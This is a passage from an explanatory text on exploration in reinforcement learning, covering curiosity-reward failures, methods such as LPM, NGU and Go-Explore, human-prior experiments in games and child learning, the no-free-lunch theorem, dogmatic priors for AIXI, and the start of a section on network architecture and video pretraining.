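When a curiosity reward misleads the agent, the training record shows the reward levelling off well above zero, one action or place taking a growing share of the agent's time, and the count of different states no longer rising. A designer can also test a curiosity reward before using it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a test with images of handwritten digits, in which a 0 always leads to the same 0 and a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. A sound reward should fall to zero for both, since there is soon nothing left to learn about either. The reward from AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction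 error, took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two cases before that. EDT, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

### Paying for improvement

Hou and colleagues proposed a bonus of their own, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which reached zero for both kinds of digit after about 150 steps. It rewards the fall in prediction error, an old idea that was long hard to compute. LPM uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other, the error model, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

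curiosity reward = expected earlier log error − current log error.

If the error halves, the bonus is ln 2, or 0.69. At the random screen, the squared error is 0.25 both before and after the update, so the bonus is zero.

A simpler design would keep a copy of the old network and compare it directly with the new one. Hou and colleagues prove that a single comparison can be negative even when the agent has gained information, and that averaging over the earlier errors prevents this. Their theorem assumes that the noise has a fixed, bell-shaped distribution. It shows that the LPM bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero, but it doesn't prove that more information always earns more reward.

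Another experiment compared bonuses in MountainCar, a small driving task, by dividing the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counting how many the agent visited. In a noisy version of the task, one extra action froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Method | Bins visited without noise (%) | Bins visited with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
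| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| ICM | 90.9 | 12.8 |

ICM's performance fell the most, as expected, because its filter lets through noise that the agent's own actions trigger. LPM's fell the least, but four of the six other methods did better than LPM without noise. With noise, LPM's lead over the disagreement method is also uncertain, because it is based on five runs and LPM's results varied by about 15 points between them.

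Results were similar in a 3-D maze with 2,176 places to visit. LPM visited the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, EDT visited slightly more places than LPM (1,276 against about 1,269). On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. So LPM helps most when the environment contains randomness that the agent can reach, and may lose some coverage otherwise.

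### A bonus that vanishes before the agent finds the goal

A bonus can also run out too early. Suppose the agent in the corridor has learned to reach the eighth door but has not yet found its key. If the bonus rewards unfamiliar states, it shrinks each time the agent reaches the eighth door, and after enough failures it falls to zero. The agent then gets no more reward for reaching the eighth door than for failing at the first, so it has no reason to keep the seven keys it has learned.

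*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a basic limitation of novelty bonuses. Once a state has lost its novelty, the bonus no longer encourages the agent to return to it, whatever might lie beyond. The designer then has to match how fast the bonus fades to how fast the policy learns, which is hard to do in advance.

The sign that curiosity is misleading the agent is a curiosity reward close to zero while the extrinsic reward is still flat. The number of states visited then levels off or falls. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) saw something like this when they extended training on hard Atari games from 200 million frames to a billion. Most scores levelled off, and some fell. On Montezuma's Revenge, only RND gained from the extra training. They suspect the bonuses collapsed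 once the agents stopped making progress, and add that settings tuned for the longer run would probably have done better.

The Never Give Up agent (NGU) gets around this by measuring novelty on two timescales. It keeps an *episodic memory*, a list of the states it has visited in the current episode, which it clears before the next one. The bonus at each step is large if the current state is unlike anything in that memory and small if it resembles several entries. A second measure, based on RND, tracks novelty throughout training and multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5. A room that the agent has entered a thousand times therefore still earns a bonus once per episode, and a completely new room can give up to five times as much. In the corridor, an attempt that reaches the eighth door would earn the bonus for eight doors, compared with one for an attempt that fails at the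 first, even after all the doors had become familiar.

The memory stores features from an encoder trained like ICM's, so that changes the agent does not cause should not count as new. To test this, the researchers built a maze whose wall pieces change at random among five colours at every step. Twenty pieces can be coloured in about 95 trillion ways, so an agent that compared raw images would count every moment as new.

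NGU was the first agent to score above zero on Pitfall! without human demonstrations or hand-made features, averaging 8,400 points. The paper reports that NGU doubled the performance of the group's base agent on the hard exploration games, and that its median score over 57 Atari games was 1,344 per cent of the human level. By default, it ran 256 copies of the game in parallel. Hou and colleagues found no official program, so they rebuilt NGU from the paper. Their version earned no extrinsic reward on Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million steps. Because that run was short and the program was their own, the result is better evidence of how much computation NGU needs than of how well it can eventually perform.

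### Detachment

An agent can also abandon a promising area before collecting all the bonuses there. Suppose a building has an east wing and a west wing, each with 50 rooms. The agent explores ten rooms in the east wing, then wanders west and finds new rooms there. While it explores the west wing, its policy changes and it forgets the route east. The eleventh room in the east would still give a full bonus, but the ten rooms on the way to it now give almost none, so no trail of rewards leads the agent back. Researchers call this *detachment*, because the agent has lost its connection to the edge of the area it had explored.

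To detect detachment, a designer needs a record of visits to each room over time, as in Bellemare and colleagues' log. Detachment appears there as a group of rooms with many visits early in training and none later, next to rooms the agent has never entered. It doesn't show up in the total number of rooms ever seen, because that total never falls. The average curiosity reward may also look normal throughout, because the agent is still earning it elsewhere.

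Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, addresses detachment by keeping an archive of the places the agent has reached and how it got there. The agent picks a place from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then tries new actions. It adds any new place it finds to the archive, so it can still return to a frontier even if its policy has changed. The door-by-door search in the corridor works the same way. It repeats the seven keys that worked, then tries a new one at the eighth door. Ali Taïga and colleagues report that Go-Explore scored 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 14,000 for the methods that first completed the game's opening level.

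This score is hard to compare with the others because, as Ali Taïga and colleagues complain, studies of exploration differ in whether the agent may reset the game and whether its controls are noisy. Both matter a great deal to a method that depends on returning to earlier states. A simulator can restore a saved state exactly, but a robot has to travel there. Repeating a recorded sequence also becomes unreliable when actions sometimes fail. If the right key fails 5 per cent of the time, the agent gets through seven doors in only about 70 per cent of attempts (0.95⁷), so it needs a policy that can recover from a failure.

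### A bonus that never fades

Bonuses that never fade can also change which policy is best, so an agent may know how to reach the goal and still prefer something else. In the corridor, a perfect agent earns the prize of 1 every 20 steps, or 0.05 per step. Pressing the button beside the random screen yields 0.25 × η per step. Once the doors have lost their novelty, the screen is the better choice if η is above 0.2. With η = 0.3, 1,000 steps at the screen yield 75, while 1,000 steps of perfect play yield 50. More training would not help, because the agent is already maximising the reward that the designer gave it.

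Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a curiosity reward changes the problem the agent solves, and that if the change persists, the trained policy may differ from the best one for the original task. The sign of this is that the extrinsic reward stalls or falls while the total reward keeps rising. The designer can check by continuing to train a saved copy of the policy with the bonus turned off (η = 0). If the extrinsic reward then climbs, the bonus was probably holding it back.

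One remedy is to lower η during training, although a fixed schedule can bring it to zero before the agent has found anything. Another is to choose a bonus that shrinks as the agent learns. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment's dynamics and rewards. In large problems, agents have to approximate information gain, for instance with an ensemble of models, and the approximation may not shrink as reliably.

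NGU takes a third approach because its episodic bonus never disappears. A single network learns a family of policies, each with a different weight on the curiosity reward, including one with a weight of zero. The curious policies keep collecting experience, and the zero-weight policy learns from it to maximise only the extrinsic reward. The designer uses the zero-weight policy when training ends, so there is no need to choose between a bonus that stops too soon and one that never stops. The drawback is a larger and more complicated learning system.

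### When the best policy for the bonus skips the informative action

Viteri and colleagues describe a failure that, unlike those above, might leave no trace in the training record. In their alarm environment, the agent's first action permanently determines whether it inspects the machine, and so learns whether the alarm will ever ring, or keeps a random display running. In both cases, it would hear the alarm if it rang. An agent that chose the display would have a high curiosity reward and varied observations, and there would be no sign in its log that it had given up the one thing worth knowing.

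Their reason for calling inspection better applies whatever the bonus. They ask whether an agent could use its own record to imitate the records that other policies would have produced. An agent that inspected can, by generating the display's output with coin tosses and copying the alarm signals from its own record. An agent that watched the display cannot work out the answer it skipped. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later, and the record so far would look the same if it never rang. In the worst case, the agent can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time.

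The three rewards that favour the display do so for related reasons:

- **Counts.** The pseudo-count bonus for an observation shrinks as that observation recurs, so it pays to spread observations over many labels. After inspection, nearly every observation is a 0. Over 64 steps, the bonuses add up to at most 16.6. An agent that keeps the display and always presses the button for the higher labels collects at least 19.5.
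- **Surprise.** The first observation is worth 2 bits of surprise either way. After that, the active display shows a colour chosen by a fair coin at every second step, which is worth 1 bit each time although the agent knows the odds exactly. The switched-off display is worth nothing.
- **Empowerment.** With the display on, the agent's buttons control which digit appears, and this gives it 1 bit of influence at every second step, or half a bit per step on average. With the display off, its buttons control nothing.

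An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection when the reward is totalled over any finite number of steps, or when later rewards are discounted. For the undiscounted total over an endless run, its choice depends on whether the number of possible worlds is finite. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many worlds and the agent initially gives each a probability above zero, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain. The proof relies on the least likely world having a fixed probability above zero, which ensures that a small average error means a small error in every world. For example, if that probability is 1 per cent and the average error, weighted by the worlds' initial probabilities, is 0.01 per cent, the error in any one world is at most 1 per cent.

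With infinitely many worlds, there may be no least likely one. In the alarm environment, the agent starts with a probability of ½ that the alarm never rings, ¼ that it rings at the first opportunity, ⅛ at the second, and so on. An agent that only watches will be almost certain after ten silent opportunities, when the probability of a later alarm is 1 in 1,025. Its average uncertainty approaches zero and its total information gain approaches 2 bits, which is what the inspecting agent gets. The two policies therefore tie, even though the watching agent would be confidently wrong about an alarm due at the ten-thousandth opportunity. Watching loses little if the designer trusts the starting probabilities and cares about average error, but it doesn't give a reliable answer in every possible world. The tie disappears if the designer discounts later rewards or fixes the number of steps.

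The exact measure of learning matters too. In another example, an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The first choice gives it 4 bits of information and the second gives it 3. But suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities for the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once changes those probabilities by a total of 1.875, while each of the three separate steps changes them by 1, for a total of 3. This reward would favor the less informative choice because the learning is split into steps.

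In a preprint, Viteri and colleagues worked out exact maximisers in constructed environments but trained no agents. They propose a score that always favours the more informative policy, but no general procedure can compute it. In their small planning study, a simplified version of the score did better than a reward for squared changes in belief in 18 of 22 sets of four or eight worlds, but their earlier benchmark had produced no such wins. For now, the practical use of the result is as a check before training. A designer can list the actions that the agent cannot undo and ask what each would reveal, since the curiosity reward may not steer the agent towards the informative one.

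### Whether gains on one game carry over

A bonus can pass all these checks and still be useful only on the task its designer tuned it for. Much of the evidence for curiosity rewards comes from Montezuma's Revenge, and researchers who compared bonuses on it often changed the learning algorithm or the amount of training at the same time. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested how much the bonuses contributed. They trained every agent for 200 million frames with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to earlier Atari agents. The agents differed only in how they explored. Some received a bonus from ICM, RND or one of two kinds of pseudo-count. The others received no bonus and used either plain ε-greedy exploration or NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights.

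On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy, while ICM did only slightly better than the agents without a bonus. RND was no better than the older pseudo-counts, so some of the progress that researchers had credited to newer bonuses may have come from other changes.

The advantage did not extend to the six other Atari games that researchers class as hard to explore with sparse rewards. On these games, ε-greedy did about as well as any of the bonuses, and on Gravitar it did clearly better. Some of the games were classed as hard because an older agent failed at them. On Freeway, for instance, ε-greedy with Rainbow averaged 32.3 points after 10 million frames, and RND averaged 32.2. Over the full set of 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by a similar amount on others, and only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy overall.

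Tuning might have explained this, since the researchers had first set each bonus's weight on Montezuma's Revenge. They therefore retuned the pseudo-count and RND bonuses on five easier games. The best weight for one of the pseudo-counts fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, and scores on those games improved, but the overall conclusion did not change.

These results seem to conflict with a smaller comparison in the large-scale curiosity study, where adding a bonus without tuning raised scores on four of five sparse-reward Atari games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that the learning algorithms may account for the difference, though they did not test this. Rainbow stores past experience and replays more often the parts it can learn most from, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that sends the agent back to repeat it. If they are right, a curiosity reward should help most when the agent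 would otherwise never reach the goal, and least when it already reaches the goal occasionally and learns well from those successes.

NGU's gains on the hard games show that Ali Taïga and colleagues' result does not apply to every bonus. But NGU changed the memory, the family of policies and the discount factors together, so its scores do not show how much the bonus contributed. A designer who runs the comparison with η = 0 on a new task should include versions of the task that were not used to choose η.

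## How human priors narrow the search

The agents in the previous two sections started with almost no knowledge of their games, so they needed a curiosity reward to explore. People usually assume from the start that a new video game's ladders are for climbing and its keys open doors, so they try only a small part of what the controls allow. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal et al., 2018) measured how much these assumptions help players by removing them one at a time.

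### Removing one prior at a time

The researchers built a browser game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, using ladders and platforms and avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. The only reward comes at the door. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but nobody told them the goal.

In most of the other versions, the researchers changed only the pictures and kept the layout, reward and shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and nobody played more than one version.

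| What the researchers changed | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects (meanings masked) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders (uses masked) | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures replace the objects (meanings reversed) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
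| No two platforms or ladders look alike (similarity masked) | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoys surround the plain blocks (objects hidden) | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual clues masked together | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

The order in which players visited objects helps explain the extra time. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. They could no longer work out from the screen what the game would reward.

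Players needed 4.3 minutes when objects were drawn as plain blocks, but 6.1 minutes when the pictures were misleading, with the enemy and the spikes drawn as coins and ice cream, and the ladders as fire. As with the brass-key rule in the corridor, a wrong prior can be worse than having no prior.

Even a plain block looks worth visiting to a player because it stands out from the background. The decoys removed this clue by filling every space on the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which did nothing. Dubey and colleagues conclude that treating distinct objects as places to explore is the most important of the priors they tested, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. They rank knowledge of what particular objects mean or can be used for below both.

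This ranking is less secure than the overall slowdown. The version with decoys also masks meanings, and the version without similarity also masks uses, so part of their effect comes from the earlier change. Decoys add 3.4 minutes to the version with plain blocks, compared with 2.5 for masking meanings alone, but removing similarity adds 2.9 minutes, the same as masking uses. Proportionally, masking meanings has a larger effect than adding decoys, because it multiplies the time by 2.4 rather than 1.8. The experiment shows that all four priors matter, but their order depends on how one measures the slowdown.

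With every visual clue masked, the players' paths became almost random. Many gave up, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty if it leaves out those who quit. Some players said they could finish only by memorising the game. Players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers tested those two assumptions separately, rotating the screen by 90 degrees or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes.

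### The prior inside a convolutional network

The game was too large for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a machine. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with uninformative textures and needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. An agent with a curiosity reward from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module needed about 4 million actions for either version.

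With the normal pictures, people were therefore about 1,300 times as efficient as the agent, and without them they were still about 600 times as efficient. The pictures account for only a small part of the gap in this game. The players in the second group could still use their knowledge of physics, their practice with arrow keys and their experience that games have goals. They may also have learned more from each attempt, which is different from starting with a better prior.

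The researchers then masked meanings, objects and uses in the smaller game, and none of these changes significantly affected the agent. This helps rule out the possibility that the altered pictures were harder to process. But when the researchers masked similarity, so that no two platforms looked alike, the agent needed nearly twice as many actions.

Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's *convolutional network*, a common design for processing images. Such a network moves small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A filter that responds to a brick surface in one corner will respond to the same surface in any other corner, so what the agent learns about standing on one brick platform carries over to the rest. If every platform has its own texture, the agent has to learn about each separately. The choice of network therefore favoured policies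 that treat similar things alike, although nobody programmed that rule.

An agent that learns "from scratch" can therefore still have a prior. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. A direct test would repeat the comparison with a network that does not share weights across positions. The averages also include only successful runs, five for each version, so they do not show whether masking made the agent fail more often.

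### When the obvious goal is the wrong one

In another game, Dubey and colleagues put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Over 30 runs, an agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward on average as the people did.

A game this simple can show that a sensible prior sometimes does worse than none, but not how often. The researchers designed it so that the usual assumption would be wrong, and they put the rewards where random movement would find them. Random movement would almost never earn anything in the corridor of 20 doors. The players also had no sign that hidden rewards existed. If they were told to finish as quickly as possible, as in the main experiment, then going straight to the princess was what the researchers had asked for.

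The game does illustrate why such a mistake can last. A player who reaches the princess has apparently succeeded, but has learned nothing on the way about the space on either side. Playing the same way again would produce the same result. In the masked games, by contrast, players kept dying, so they at least knew they had something left to learn.

### Teaching, age and expertise

Psychologists have found similar effects in situations closer to ordinary learning. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 children between four and six a toy made of coloured pipes. It had four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a musical pad and a mirror that reversed the child's face. An adult told 25 of the children that she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. For the others, she either broke off after the same demonstration, set off the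 squeaker as if by accident, or demonstrated nothing.

The children then played alone. Those in the teaching group found an average of 0.72 of the three other functions, against 1.15 to 1.3 in the other groups. They spent 68 per cent of their time on the squeaker and tried four kinds of action, while the other groups tried between five and six.

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a reasonable inference. A helpful adult who knows the toy would show everything it does, so her silence about other functions is evidence that there are none. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy has one function or several, and expects a teacher to leave some out only 10 per cent of the time. After a lesson with a single function, the probability that there is only one rises to

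0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91.

If the adult sets off the squeaker by accident, and the accident is equally likely with either kind of toy, the probability stays at 0.5. The child in the first case has less reason to keep looking, although the toy is the same.

A newer study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025), partly confirms the result. It tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a different toy. Children who watched a lesson again tried fewer kinds of action, 4.4 on average, compared with about six in the other groups. They also found fewer extra functions than children who played without any intervention. But the difference in functions found between them and the other experimental groups did not pass the stricter threshold set for making two comparisons.

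Zsoldos and Király also let some children find a function for themselves before the adult said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children spent as much of their time on that function as the children who had watched a demonstration, but the researchers found no significant loss of exploration compared with free play. Another analysis of the same data found fewer kinds of action after teaching in general, so it is unclear whether this form of teaching is an exception. The teacher's wording may also matter. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, a review of research on teaching, argues that teachers can reduce the effect by making their intentions clear, and reports that children copy inefficient actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it".

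Another comparison is between children and adults, who have had longer to form expectations. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, used a machine that lit up when the right objects, called "blickets", were on it. Some participants first saw evidence that one blicket was enough, and others saw evidence that the machine needed two together. Everyone then watched tests of three new objects, D, E and F. D failed three times alone and E failed once, but the machine lit up whenever D and F were on it together, with or without E.

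These results fit either rule, because F could have activated the machine by itself if one blicket is enough, while D must also be a blicket if the machine needs two. Among those whose earlier evidence supported the two-object rule, 92 per cent of the children but only 25 per cent of the adults called D a blicket. The researchers also asked which objects participants would use to turn the machine on, in case adults understood the word differently. Of the 25 children, 21 chose more than one object, while 18 of the 28 adults chose one. Where the earlier evidence supported the more familiar single-object rule, children and adults did not differ significantly.

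The adults' prior is probably a good one for most machines, so the children's advantage applies to unusual cases. Lucas and colleagues point out that adults would do better if we judged learners by how often they are right in familiar situations. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (2015) suggests that growing knowledge may make people less open to new ideas, or that young brains may be inherently more flexible but somewhat less efficient. Only the first explanation attributes the difference to the prior. The original study's participants came from university preschools, children's museums and undergraduate courses, but *When children are better learners than adults are* (Gopnik, 2017) reports the same pattern among children in Peru and children in Oakland enrolled in Head Start, a US programme for low-income families.

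In chess, a familiar solution can keep players from finding a better one, even when they are looking for it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave players positions with a well-known winning method and a better but less familiar one. The well-known method reduced experts' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker. Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes one such position, in which players saw a smothered mate, a standard pattern where a knight traps a king behind its own pieces, and missed a faster checkmate. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, the players found the faster checkmate.

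*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports a second study by the same group, which followed experts' eye movements. The first idea drew the players' attention to information that fitted it, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. *Einstellung* is the German term for this mental set. An instruction to search more widely may therefore have little effect if the first idea still determines where the person looks.

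The effect was found before the chess studies and does not require much expertise. Bilalić and colleagues describe Abraham Luchins's 1942 experiment, in which people solved five water-jug puzzles by the same method. More than 80 per cent then missed a shorter method on the next two. When only the short method would solve a later puzzle, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of a group that had not practised the long one. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* reports that many laboratories have since replicated the effect with novices and experts.

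However, more knowledge does not always narrow the search further. In the chess experiments, the strongest players were the least susceptible. Drawing on earlier theories of expertise, Bilalić and colleagues suggest this may be because improving players learn finer distinctions between positions and more possible responses to each, so they acquire alternatives along with habits.

### Why a search needs some prior

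Priors can mislead, but doing without them is not safer in general. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997, shows that all search methods that never repeat an option do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning rewards to a finite set of options.

The argument is easy to check with four keys that each give a reward of 0 or 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments of rewards. Suppose all are equally likely and the agent tries the first key, which gives 1 in eight assignments and 0 in the other eight. If it gives 0, each of the other three keys gives 1 in four of the remaining eight assignments. The agent has learned nothing about the untried keys, so no rule for choosing the next one can beat any other. The same is true after every later try, and with any number of keys.

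An agent can do better than average only if some assignments are more likely than others. In the corridor with brass and steel keys, for example, the right key at a door might be brass 90 per cent of the time. An agent that tries the brass keys first would then find the right key in 1.7 tries on average, compared with 3.3 for one that tries the steel keys first and 2.5 for one with no preference.

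The theorem's main assumption, that every assignment is equally likely, describes most real tasks poorly. A slider with 20 settings that each give a reward of 0 or 1 has 1,048,576 possible assignments, but the reward changes at most once from one end to the other in only 40 of them. An engineer who expects neighbouring settings to give similar results is assuming that the task falls within a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and is usually right. The theorem therefore does not imply that all methods perform equally well in practice, or that a human-like prior is the best one to have.

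The theorem does help locate priors in methods that appear to have none. The door-by-door search in the corridor needs at most 61 tries because it assumes that a key that opened a door before will open it again. If the locks changed at random after every try, the agent's record of past keys would be useless. The theorem compares methods only by how many different options they try, so a method that takes less computation, or avoids repeating itself, can still be better without any knowledge of the task.

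A prior that is too weak can also reduce how much reward an agent earns. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with software for testing theoretical agents, compared two agents in a small maze with a single source of reward. The first knew the layout and only had to find the source. The second treated every square as a separate place where a source might be, so finding one did not change its estimates for the rest. It kept exploring after it had found the only source and earned less on average than the first.

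### A false belief that the agent never tests

One response to the no-free-lunch theorem is to give every possible environment some probability and revise those probabilities with experience. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this approach. It starts with a *universal prior*, which gives every environment that a computer program could describe a probability above zero, usually a higher one if the program is short. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

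The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. For pure prediction, changing the language changes the number of errors by no more than a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent that acts has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next observation whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so some universal priors can keep it from ever taking the action that would correct them.

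A case with two levers shows how. The left lever pays 0.2 each time. In reality, the right lever pays 1 each time, but the agent begins with two hypotheses:

- With probability 0.1, the right lever pays 1 each time.
- With probability 0.9, the first pull of the right lever ends all rewards forever.

Pulling the left lever forever is worth 0.2 per step under both hypotheses. Pulling the right lever has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 per step, so the agent pulls the left one. Both hypotheses predicted the resulting 0.2 with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the false hypothesis is now

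0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9.

It is still 0.9 after a million pulls. The agent earns 0.8 less per step than the best policy, yet it predicts its own rewards correctly. It would try the right lever only if it expected less than 0.1 per step from the left one.

The agent avoids the test because it expects a permanent loss. Pessimism alone would not stop it. If the false hypothesis were that the right lever always gives 0 reward but does no further harm, a test would reduce the agent's reward by at most 0.2, and an agent with three or more pulls left would make it.

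Leike and Hutter call a prior of this kind *dogmatic* and show how to construct one for any policy that a computer can carry out. They take an ordinary universal prior and add an environment that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure from it. They set the weights so that, while the agent follows the policy, the added environment has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. Departing from the policy is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent follows the policy as long as doing so is worth more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the added environment has a probability of about 0.91, and any departure is worth at most about 0.09.

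The construction still gives the true environment a probability above zero, so keeping every possibility open doesn't guarantee that the agent will test the true one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to a further class of priors by pairing each environment with a punishing twin and giving the twin much more weight. But in both cases someone has to design the prior around a particular policy. The theorem shows that a universal prior can be this bad, but it doesn't suggest that an ordinary one is likely to be.

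The dogmatic agent is also a poor model of the people described above. The children had no reason to fear that pressing another part of the toy would break it for good, and the chess players could have examined other moves with almost no effort. They stopped because they expected little from further search, or because their attention stayed on the first idea. Their behaviour, like the dogmatic agent's, produced no evidence against the assumption behind it.

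The usual remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploring does not look worthwhile under its current beliefs. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes two such methods. BayesExp switches to an information-seeking policy whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. In the two-lever case, one pull of the right lever would settle the question and gain 0.47 bits on average, so the agent would pull it if the threshold were lower. *Thompson sampling* picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. About one draw in ten would select the hypothesis that the right lever pays, so the agent would have a 90 per cent chance of testing that lever within 22 draws. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of AIXI's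 failure and Thompson sampling as a way to alleviate it.

Both methods meet a standard called *weak asymptotic optimality*, which AIXI in general does not. The standard requires the average gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best available to shrink to zero over time. Thompson sampling can be slow to close this gap. In Aslanides's maze, none of its 50 runs found the source of reward in the first 50 steps, because the agent spent long periods acting on wrong hypotheses.

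The standard also compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present situation. If the right lever really ends all rewards, an agent that pulls it has a gap of zero from then on, since no policy could earn anything. The same forced exploration that frees an agent from a false fear will also lead it into a real *trap*, a state from which it can never recover the reward it has lost. Before the first pull, the agent can't tell the two cases apart from its own experience. It would need knowledge from elsewhere, such as a warning from someone who has seen the lever pulled.

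## Giving an agent prior knowledge

An agent that cannot safely test an action has to rely on knowledge from someone who has already tried it. The four main ways to give an agent this knowledge are to build it into the agent's network, train the agent on recordings of people, train a model to predict the effects of actions, and use a language model to identify goals worth trying.

Suppose a visitor to the corridor of 20 doors films herself opening the first 15 and then gives up. An agent that copies her still has to search the last five at random, but that leaves only 4^5 = 1,024 sequences instead of 1.1 trillion. If it copies each choice correctly only 90 per cent of the time, it gets past the first 15 doors in about 21 per cent of its tries, and the expected number of tries rises to about 5,000. The film therefore removes almost all of the search even when the agent copies it imperfectly.

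| Source of the prior | What it costs | What it rules out or discourages | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Little, once someone has a suitable design | Policies that the network represents badly | The task has a regularity that the designer knows |
| Human demonstrations | Recording, labelling and pretraining | Behaviour that no person showed | Random behaviour almost never reaches a first reward |
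| Learned world model | Computation, and experience to train it on | Anything the model predicts wrongly | Real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous |
| Language model's judgement | Many queries, and a way to describe the agent's situation | Goals that seem dull or odd to people | There are too many possible goals, and common sense applies to them |

### Network architecture

In the masked-game experiments, a convolutional network learned faster when similar things looked alike, which is one example of a prior in a network's design. The board game Go gives another. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) attributes the superhuman play of AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught program from DeepMind, to convolutional networks and reinforcement learning alone. Such networks suit Go because the rules are the same at every point on the board and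 a stone's survival depends first on its neighbours.

Chess fits less well, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row and a bishop can capture a piece at the far end of the board. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* notes that the successor program AlphaZero still reached superhuman strength at chess without human knowledge. So if the agent can practise enough, a poor fit may slow learning without preventing it. But even a good fit doesn't determine what the agent should try first, so it leaves the problem of sparse reward largely unsolved.

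### Human video before reinforcement learning

Researchers often study that problem in Minecraft, a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. The player gathers materials and crafts tools, and each tool gives access to further materials. Getting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, stone tools, iron ore and a furnace. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

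Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that gathering a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks half the time would manage this about once in 10^18 attempts. They gave their agent a prior in stages:

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, for 1,962 hours in the largest version.
2. An inverse model, like the one in ICM, learned from these recordings to infer the player's actions. It got 90.6 per cent of key presses right on recordings it had not seen.
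3. The inverse model labelled about 70,000 hours of web video with the actions that the players had probably taken.
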